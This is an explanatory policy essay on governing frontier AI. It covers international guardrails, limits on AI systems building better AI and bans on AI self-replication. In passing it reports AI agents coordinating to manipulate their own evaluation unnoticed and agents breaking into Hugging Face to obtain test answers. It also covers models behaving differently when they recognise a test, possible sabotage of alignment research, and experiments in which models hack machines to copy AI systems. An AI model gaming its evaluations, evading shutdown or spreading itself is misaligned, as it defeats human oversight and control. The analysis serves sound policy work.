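No government with a frontier developer on its territory could comply with a literal reading of the control guardrail today. If nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend, the only certain way to comply would be to stop using such models, which Burnham has not proposed. The guardrail must therefore mean something weaker, such as a duty to try, but Burnham has not said how hard a government would have to try.

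Its second half, noticing problems and intervening, is easier to turn into a rule. A government could require developers to have people read a minimum share of the alerts their monitors raise, or limit the number of agents to what their staff can supervise. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 2,100 working days, which would be expensive, but large companies could afford it. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing the monitor's logs with the reviewers' records, if the company gave them access.

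Transparency would probably be the easiest guardrail to put into law. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before Parliament, would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. A similar law could require AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. The Compact would have to define an incident and set a deadline, and Burnham has done neither. It would also have to cover models that only the developer uses because, according to ai-monitor, the institute found that companies use their strongest models internally for months before any outside body can examine them.

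A reporting duty also covers only incidents that the developer has noticed. Before about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, some 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation without OpenAI noticing. Unless it also required adequate monitoring, a law punishing late reports might even discourage a company from looking hard for incidents.

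The AI Security Institute, whose services Burnham has offered to other countries, is the obvious candidate to carry out independent checks. It has technical expertise and, unlike METR at Anthropic, belongs to a state. But Burnham has only asked companies to be open with it, so they could refuse, and an American or Chinese company might have good reason to keep its most valuable secrets from a British agency. A government that took this guardrail seriously would have to give evaluators a legal right of entry and decide whose evaluators to accept. Evaluators would also need better tests, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

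The fourth guardrail describes how the public should feel, which no inspector can verify. Governments could fund medical research and claim to have complied. Keeping AI away from bad actors is more concrete, but it might require restrictions on publishing model weights, and governments disagree about who the bad actors are. The US government, for example, treats many Chinese companies as a security risk.

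The guardrails mostly cover what developers do. Burnham has not said who would check whether a government was complying, whether the Compact would apply to armies and intelligence services, or what would happen after a breach. The G20 has no inspectors or courts and decides by consensus, so the likely penalty is criticism at the next summit. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would permit military strikes. Many penalties fall between these two, such as refusing to sell chips to a country that bars evaluators, but Burnham's proposal mentions none of them.

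### Which humans keep control

The principle also leaves open which humans should be in control. A dictator with a loyal robot army would satisfy it, as would a few owners of obedient AI systems. The Compact targets AI that escapes supervision, and it would do little about gradual disempowerment.

Burnham clearly wants more than this. He said that AI's "future must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but none of the four guardrails contains that idea, and China could hardly sign an agreement that did. The principle's wording is acceptable to both democracies and autocracies because it leaves out the democratic content. That may be an acceptable compromise for a safety agreement, but voters would need other protection for their influence.

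### What the main powers have said

Three months before Burnham's speech, G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, under the American presidency. In their *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026), they asked each government to set its own rules for new technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" in doing so. They expected consumers to decide through free competition which AI models served them best. The ministers discussed public services, skills, copyright and supply chains, but not the possibility of losing control of AI. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that all twenty members, which include Britain, had agreed.

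This position leaves some room for the Compact. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), the same ministers accepted new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. AI that builds its own successors is a strong candidate for such regulation. The ministers also supported international standards and voluntary cooperation, so Britain could present a voluntary Compact as consistent with what everyone signed in September. Mandatory inspections by foreigners would be much harder to reconcile with it. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), from a meeting in Cape Town under South Africa's presidency, has similar language about what each jurisdiction is entitled to do, which suggests that the reluctance is not only American.

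Meanwhile, when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to talk directly with each other about the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official versions of the agreement. The main difference is that the White House version uses "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither version defines an incident or commits either government to report one.

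Even so, the channel could be useful. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick call could prevent retaliation, and it would require little trust because both sides want to avoid an accidental war. But the channel would operate only after people had lost control of a system, so it would not make such a loss less likely.

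Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that the two countries needed joint guardrails, but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the most specific outcome on television. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". No written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

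Bessent's wording also sets a low standard. An officer who approves machine-selected targets every few seconds is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Bessent ruled out autonomy only for major operations, so it is unclear whether smaller ones need any human involvement. Because the understanding has no written text, each government can interpret it as it likes, and neither could show that the other had broken it.

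Both powers have thus come close to endorsing Burnham's principle, at least in speech. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. A president who doubts the danger may sign a general principle because it requires no action, but refuse the inspections needed to enforce it.

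*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs American and Chinese support. That seems right, because most of the companies the Compact is meant to restrain are American or Chinese. Britain has some leverage, including a respected testing institute and authority over Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but not enough to make either country accept a rule it dislikes. A short statement endorsing human control looks achievable in 2027, but an agreement with independent checks on American and Chinese developers looks unlikely unless one of those governments becomes much more worried about AI.

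### A principle first, or rules first

The best argument for starting with a principle is that governments can agree on one now. Negotiators would need years to settle inspection rights, and the technology would change in the meantime. Once governments agree on a principle, technical bodies can update the standards beneath it without reopening the agreement. Governments dealt with damage to the ozone layer in this order. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on harmful chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later.

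A principle could also prepare governments for a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only after one. It recommends that governments draft treaty texts in advance and agree on red lines, which some campaigners also want. If an AI system then caused a disaster, leaders would have a text to sign within weeks. But people might not be able to recover from the first crisis, so the chance that a crisis will make agreement possible is a better reason to prepare drafts than to postpone rules.

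Those who want binding rules first can point to Britain's record. In 2023 it hosted the first global summit on AI safety, where the United States and China both signed a declaration about the risks. The summit was useful, because Britain launched the AI Security Institute there, and without the institute Burnham would not have had the letter. But three years after the declaration, neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding international limit on its most capable models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, has called for "a new multi-national treaty" on the safe development of superintelligence.

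A vague principle can also delay rules directly. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. If negotiations drag on, the Compact will delay the only binding rules that Burnham's government could pass without other governments' consent. Waiting protects British companies from rules their rivals don't face, but it also makes Britain less convincing when it asks other governments to regulate their own companies.

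On balance, starting with a principle is sensible if governments attach a timetable to it and keep legislating in the meantime. The countries that signed the Vienna Convention also agreed to keep negotiating limits, with 1987 as their target. Burnham has set no such date for turning the guardrails into obligations. Incident reporting would be a good first obligation, because it needs no foreign inspectors and the United States and China have already agreed to a channel that could carry the reports. The AI Security Institute could use its standards for Miami to define an incident and propose a reporting deadline measured in hours.

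## Limits on AI systems that build better AI systems

Reports about dangerous AI are useful only if people have time to act on them, and recursive self-improvement could leave very little time. Campaigners, legislators and AI companies have therefore proposed restricting the use of AI to build better AI. Governments could ban this use, require human approval for it, or cap the share of compute that goes into research. They could also rely on companies to add safeguards once AI speeds up their research past a chosen threshold.

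Any such rule must define self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term only for fully autonomous development, which no system can manage yet. But Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, note that Anthropic's models already write more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its codebase. A law that applied only to full autonomy might take effect too late, while one that covered all AI assistance would outlaw most current programming at the leading developers.

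### Drawing a line inside ordinary work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full self-improvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a passage in which Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data or make chip calculations more efficient, as they have for years. At the other, each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

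The same task can fall at different points on this spectrum. Suppose an engineer asks a model to make a data-loading program run faster. That is routine maintenance, even though it means the next model will be ready slightly sooner. If an AI agent tries a thousand such changes overnight and keeps the ones that work, it is doing automated research. But an inspector looking at any single change would see only routine maintenance.

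| Limit | What it prohibits | Who measures it | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Using AI to improve AI | A regulator inspecting research | Calling research ordinary programming |
| Human approval | Changes that no person has approved | The developer, with outside inspectors checking its logs | Approving hundreds of changes at once |
| Compute cap | Spending more than a set share of compute on research | The developer, and later an outside auditor | Counting research as customer use |
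| Company threshold | Nothing, until the company says it has met the threshold | The company | Choosing a favourable measure |

### A complete ban

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, seeks a joint international response to extinction risk that would last at least 20 years. One of its conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". According to *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), other conditions would prevent AI systems from breaking out of their environment and limit their general intelligence.

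A ban avoids the need to negotiate a quota. But applied literally, it would require engineers to give up their coding assistants. Inspectors could find thousands of AI agents running experiments in a data centre, but would struggle to show that an engineer's new algorithm came from a conversation with a chatbot at home. According to the critique, the plan's conditions are fairly costly, and the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular.

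One reader in the discussion of *A Narrow Path* doubted that the condition was worth including, because it covers few dangers that the other conditions miss. If a plan limits how intelligent AI systems may become, self-improvement is harmless as long as that limit holds. However, AI researchers could find algorithms that make the limit easier to break in secret. Another reader pointed out that monitoring large data centres does not easily stop progress in algorithms. The MIRI draft's cap on training computation has the same problem. A ban on AI research by AI would slow that progress if governments could enforce it, but the small-scale work on algorithms that most undermines the other limits would also be the hardest to detect.

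### Human approval as a speed limit

Requiring human approval would let developers keep using their AI tools. Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 said that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Approval gives people a chance to refuse a change, and it also slows research if it takes long enough.

Consider a research project that takes 100 days. AI learns to do 90 percent of the work ten times faster, so those 90 days shrink to 9. The other 10 percent stays at human speed and still takes 10 days. The project now takes 19 days, and the whole runs 100 ÷ 19 = 5.3 times faster. In general, if people must do a share *h* of the original work and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the speed-up is

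1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*h*.

| Share of work at human speed | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses similar reasoning to question how much a company speeds up when its coding gets faster. If half of the work is not coding and nothing can replace it, even instant coding could at most double useful output. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025, but that does not mean its research was moving eight times as fast.

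The table also shows why requiring human approval for a training run only weakly limits the speed of research. If approval takes 1 percent of the original effort, research could still become up to a hundred times faster. To keep research from more than doubling in speed, people would have to keep doing half of the original work, which would be very expensive for a company once machines could do it.

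The pressure to shorten the human step also grows as everything else gets faster. In the example, human work grows from a tenth of the schedule before automation to more than half afterwards. Halving that work to five days would cut the project to 14 days and raise the speed-up from 5.3 to 7.1. A manager who is behind a competitor would quickly notice that gain. A law could require a minimum number of hours per decision, but it could not make reviewers spend those hours thinking.

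### Whether the human step would stay meaningful

The test of control in McKee's *Who Can Say No?* (2026) requires someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and who has something to lose by failing to act. An engineer who approves a training run designed by AI can usually stop it, but detecting a problem is harder if AI systems produce the design, the code and the safety test faster than the engineer can read them.

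Leading developers seem to be moving toward that arrangement. Piper (2026) reports in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, with people eventually reading the results of its experiments and reviewing its reports. People at Anthropic already read only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the company's monitor flags.

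McKee recommends naming a person responsible for each consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents follow. This would make it harder to hide a thousand changes behind one general permission. McKee also recommends that developers publish how long they take to build and to check a system. If they can build one in 19 days but need 30 to check it, the next system will be ready before they finish checking the last. Unlike a count of signatures, these figures would show when approval had become a formality.

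Inspectors could also slip flawed proposals into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. Human review could probably stay meaningful for a few large decisions, such as whether to start training a new model, but hardly for the thousands of smaller changes in between.

### A cap on research compute

Another way to slow self-improvement is to limit the compute available for it. In the 80,000 Hours interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. The MIRI draft limits the size of each training run, whereas this rule would also limit the compute used for experiments and for the AI agents that conduct them.

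Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its compute for research. The cap would cut its research compute to a third of the current amount. Research would then run at a little under half its former pace, by the AI Futures Project's rule that ten times as much compute makes self-improvement five times as fast. But the cap limits the share of compute used for research, not the amount. Once the company's total compute had tripled, it would have as much for research as before the cap, though still less than it would have had without one.

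A company at the cap would have to add four chips for customers for every chip it added for research, so it would have a strong reason to get AI into more workplaces. Kokotajlo would welcome this, and says it would be much better if AI companies automated their own jobs last. That order makes sense if the main danger is a sudden loss of control, but if gradual disempowerment is the greater worry, the cap could make things worse by speeding up the replacement of other workers.

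A California bill, SB 27, would put a similar cap into law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that it would apply from April 2027 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it in December 2026 without fixing the percentage. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they also describe several ways around it:

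- Models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP are exempt, so a company could move its research to smaller models.
- Each developer chooses how to count its computing operations, and one with a varied mix of chips could choose a method that makes research look small.
- A start-up could use a large developer's model for AI research without counting toward the developer's cap, and the results might find their way back.

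Developers would have to report how they divide their compute, but the reports would not need independent verification until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect. Compute is still easier to check than human attention, because chips leave records of what they run. If verification started with the cap, and smaller models counted too, the cap would probably be the most enforceable of the four limits.

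### Adding a waiting period

SB 27 would also make developers wait a set period after the last change to a new model's weights before using it to improve frontier AI. During that period, they could still train it further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a similar rule, with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days that an agency could lengthen. Such a wait has an advantage over human approval because nobody under pressure could shorten it. It would also give evaluators time to examine a model before developers used it to build its successor.

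Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Both are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing will bring.

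A fixed wait before using each new model has more effect when new models arrive quickly. If an automated laboratory could produce a new generation every 30 days, a 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 90 days, assuming older models contributed nothing to the research, though in practice they would contribute a lot. Lifland and colleagues therefore value the wait mainly for slowing progress after AI has taken over research, and rely on the compute cap to slow it now. They worry that the exemption for smaller models would defeat the wait, since a newly trained small model can already beat the older, larger models that would still be available during a wait of several months.

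### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

A company that sets a threshold for automated research has to measure how much AI is helping. The most detailed public attempt so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

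METR then compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved in two periods, using the company's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

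*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) sets out the main limitations of METR's central estimate that AI progress became 1.9 times as fast. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The tests mostly have clear right answers, so they are weaker evidence about messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. About 80 percent of the extra 0.9 would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

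Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August, under human supervision, is weaker evidence than METR's because the company had its own Claude models rate the work, in effect judging Claude's contribution. As a rough comparison, even if Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else stayed at human speed, research would run only about 1.35 times faster (1 ÷ 0.74). If METR's estimate is about right, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead, and a limit that applied only to AI-led research would not cover that work.

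Asking employees is less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR's research had also shown that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them.

### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

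Anthropic (2023) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. The policy contains a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just short of a doubling, and according to Brinsa, the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

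METR's confidence interval includes 2, so even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic it could not determine whether the company was above or below the threshold. Zinner reports that on 9 November Anthropic said its new Mythos 5.2 model had probably not met the threshold by itself. The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. These statements are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Declaring early that it had met the threshold was also sensible, since a company that waits for proof of an acceleration will act only after it has happened.

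Anthropic kept using AI to build AI after the declaration. On 30 November Amodei announced several further measures, which he presented as voluntary. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. The company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security are still not good enough.

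Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. They put Anthropic at risk of falling behind, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

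Häggström finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if it took six more generations of Claude to reach a point of no return, and nobody made any progress during the waits, they would delay that point by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees from competitors, and argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Häggström's criticism of the 14-day figure is persuasive, but whether Anthropic should stop alone is harder to say, because rivals could continue.

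A company threshold is therefore a useful warning, but it is a weak limit because the company chooses the measure, decides when it has met the threshold and can rewrite the policy. Anthropic rewrote its policy three times between late April and early July 2026. Legislation could give these decisions to someone else. In June, Anthropic proposed outside tests for automated research and a government power to block a model's deployment. Amodei now also wants testers to be able to block training inside the company. This improves on the June proposal because a model can help build its successor long before any customer uses it.

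### The case against limits

Some critics doubt that self-improvement is the right thing to regulate. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system able to build a more capable successor would have reason to fear it, much as people have reason to fear more capable AI. If so, runaway self-improvement is less likely than most models assume, and regulators should concentrate on other risks. The argument may hold for a system that pursues its own goals and can refuse to work. It is less reassuring about obedient systems, which would improve their successors because a company told them to. Companies are already giving those instructions.

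A stronger objection is that limits could hold back the research meant to make AI safe. Kokotajlo, who supports a slowdown, suspects that human researchers alone could not solve alignment even in a decade, whereas the AI researchers that Plan A relies on might need only a few years. AI already helps with ordinary security too. Anthropic recently found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh notes that its models found many of them. A complete ban on AI improving AI could rule out much of this work.

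Exempting safety research, as SB 27 and Anthropic's waiting period both do, keeps the benefits of that research but weakens the limit. Teaching a model to follow complicated instructions more reliably makes it both safer to use and better at research, so companies would have an incentive to describe such work as safety research. Lawmakers could narrow the loophole by making companies publish the results of exempt projects, or by letting an outside body decide which ones qualify. Under SB 27, California's emergency services office could also require developers to devote a minimum amount of compute to safety.

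Using AI for alignment research depends on the AI being honest. A system that only seemed aligned could sabotage the research or pass its goals on to its successor. The AI Futures Project considers such a system the most likely reason Plan A would fail. People would need time to establish that the AI systems were trustworthy before relying on them for this research. Limits that slow capability research but exempt safety work would provide some of that time, even if companies abused part of the exemption.

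## Limits on AI systems copying themselves

Rules on self-improvement depend on people knowing where an AI system is running and being able to switch it off. People might lose both abilities if a system copied itself onto other people's computers. Scientists and campaigners have therefore proposed banning autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes and runs copies of itself without human approval. A separate proposal would limit copying that people have approved. If the law someday gave some AI systems rights, including a vote, their ability to multiply could give them, or whoever paid for the copies, control of an electorate.

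### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, among the participants: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The group proposed several red lines, meaning behaviours or uses of AI that are prohibited outright. The first in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists presented the list the next day to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

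The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, added a deadline of the end of 2026 for governments to agree on red lines and have robust enforcement working. Its signatories include more than 300 prominent people, 15 of them Nobel or Turing laureates. One example on the campaign's list would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can replicate "without explicit human authorization". Another would prohibit systems that cannot be shut down immediately if people lose control of them. But the campaign does not endorse any particular red line, and it leaves the hardest work, defining them, to scientists and diplomats. This probably helped it attract signatures.

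With less than four weeks left, governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. The organisers had also described a more modest goal for 2026, which was for a UN resolution or a group of willing states to open treaty negotiations. The closest step so far is a statement of 22 September by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before release, and ask UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

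In a speech to the General Assembly that week, Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). UN officials continue to call for international action. Volker Türk, the human rights chief, called for international red lines in early September, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework completed at the end of that year would come almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline. When the Call was launched, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* doubted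 that the United States and China would slow down to enact red lines, and so far they have not.

### What counts as a copy

AI companies copy their models all the time. When more customers log on, data-centre software loads the model onto more machines, and it removes those copies when demand falls. Agents also start other agents to share a task. Nobody approves each copy, so ordinary services would constantly break the red line if it required approval every time. But if a general permission were enough, an agent told to use whatever resources it needed might never break it.

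*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication more narrowly, as an agent installing a complete, working copy of itself, including the model weights and the software around them, on other machines "without human supervision". A test in the report shows how hard this definition is to apply. In the test, an agent runs a service while an automated process keeps closing parts of it to free up machines. If the agent starts a replacement on another cluster, it may be doing its job or evading a shutdown, depending on what its operator wanted.

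The Beijing wording gives mixed results when applied to particular cases.

| Case | Would the Beijing wording prohibit it? |
|---|---|
| A data centre adds 500 copies of a chatbot during a busy hour | No, if a standing instruction counts as approval |
| An agent rents a server and installs a weaker model to help it | Probably not, because the new system is neither a copy nor as capable |
| A criminal tells an agent to spread across other people's computers | Arguably not, because a human approved and helped |
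| An agent copies itself to a machine nobody gave it | Yes |

The criminal's case is the most serious gap. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that scientists at a later IDAIS meeting in London warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Some of those people might release a replicating system on purpose. A better rule would require that the owner of each machine had agreed to run the copy and that an identified person could stop it. Investigators could check both afterwards without working out what the system intended.

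Both the Beijing statement and the Global Call's example also prohibit the ability to replicate, whether or not a system ever uses it. Inspectors can test for this ability before a model's release, whereas a ban on conduct alone would take effect only after a system had copied itself. However, the latest tests suggest that some models on the market already have much of this ability.

### What the tests have found

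*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by Palisade Research, separates propensity (whether a system tries to copy itself) from capability (whether it would succeed). Most of the evidence is about capability.

The AI Security Institute divides self-replication into component tasks, such as obtaining computing power, and tests models on each one in a sealed environment with simulated companies. A model that fails these tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine them. In results from the third quarter of 2025, the institute found that several component skills were improving, though only in controlled, simplified settings.

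Palisade was the first to test the whole sequence. Its researchers had models break into a computer, install a working AI model there and pass the task to it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, compared with about 6 percent for Anthropic's flagship model a year earlier, according to the website Live in the Future. But the researchers had put weaknesses in the target machines, as reported in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so Opus must have installed some other model. The experiment shows that a strong model can spread a weaker one, and the Beijing wording may not cover that.

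University researchers have since built a prototype virus that runs AI models on the computers it infects and uses the models to work out how to infect more, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes in *Import AI 467* (2026). In October two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), tested whether a system could spread without any large computers, using cheap internet-connected household devices. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process in a simplified test. The researchers had removed some security measures, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*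 (2026). If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach the same level by the end of 2026.

Z.ai also signed the Global Call. The campaign left the wording of every red line open, so Z.ai has not broken a promise. But if governments adopted the campaign's example as written, they might have to ban a model that Z.ai sells.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two studies they reviewed conflict. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it omits the most important results. But their concern that laboratory tests may not predict real-world behaviour also applies to the newer studies. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to solve this problem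 for the most dangerous abilities. For example, it would be unethical to release a replicating system onto the internet to see how far it got.

The strongest models can probably copy an AI system between poorly protected computers if someone tells them to. It is much less clear whether they could do this on well-defended computers, and there is little evidence that models would try to spread without being told. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so to get the answers to a test, not to spread.

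### Customer checks and duties to shut down

The Beijing scientists wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and to allow AI products into world markets only if they came from countries whose rules had passed an international audit. Developers would have to prove that their systems could not cross a red line. The organisers of the Global Call suggest a treaty, national licensing and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All these measures apply to developers before a system escapes. Once a system has started to spread, the outcome depends more on the owners of the computers it runs on.

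An AI system that rents servers needs an account and a means of payment. Cloud providers could verify each customer's identity, much as banks do to prevent money laundering, and require a named person to answer for every large account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, mainly because of hackers. If a provider noticed an account that kept installing copies of a model, it could phone the named person and suspend the account if nobody could explain the activity. Fraudsters still get past banks' checks by using front companies or stolen identities, and an AI system might do the same or pay someone to open the account. The checks would at least slow the spread of copies and leave records that could help trace them.

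Governments could also require developers and cloud providers to shut a system down within hours of a warning and alert other providers. Companies would need protection from lawsuits over good-faith mistakes, or many would hesitate to cut off a paying customer. The duty would be most useful for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. OpenAI, for example, could shut down and encrypt the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack because the company still controlled it.

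Neither measure would do much about copies on hijacked household devices, because no provider rents out those devices and checks the customer. Zhou and Freeman expect such a system to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it has no central point. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would become a million in about two months. The table shows how long the copies that survive a clean-up would need to restore the original number.

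| Share of copies removed | Time to recover |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 days |
| 99% | 20 days |
| 99.9% | 30 days |

Each further factor of ten adds only ten more days. Defenders would therefore have to repeat the clean-up every few weeks or close the weakness that let the system in. For cheap devices, closing it often means persuading a manufacturer to update products it no longer sells. The most useful rules for systems of this kind would apply earlier. They would require device makers to provide security updates for longer, and developers to test for replication before publishing a model's weights, because the weights could not be recalled afterwards.

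A ban on autonomous replication would protect people's ability to switch AI systems off. It would not stop a company from running a billion obedient copies of a model with full approval, which is how most replacement of human work would happen. It also would not stop a government from recognising a group of digital minds as citizens and then letting them multiply.

### Selection among minds that copy themselves

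A digital mind is a software system that may have interests or moral status of its own. People disagree about whether any existing system has either, and no country lets an AI system vote. The philosophical arguments for limiting lawful copying concern a future in which some systems do have interests or moral status and the law recognises this.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued that evolution rewards whatever leaves the most descendants, and so may not produce the richer lives people tend to expect from it. Humans spend a lot of effort on music, humour, friendship and play. Minds that put all their effort into work and copying could come to outnumber those that still enjoyed themselves. In a bleaker scenario, minds break up into specialised parts that hire out their services to one another, and eventually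 nobody is left who experiences anything. Bostrom presented these as possibilities to guard against, not as forecasts.

Software can copy itself quickly, so competition among digital minds could make leisure rare much faster than biological evolution would. Suppose two digital minds have the same abilities. One puts all its income into making copies and doubles in number every month. The other spends half its income on things it enjoys and doubles every two months. After two years, there are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) minds of the first kind and 2¹² (4,096) of the second. The second kind then makes up only about one mind in 4,000, even though nobody attacked it and its numbers grew the whole time.

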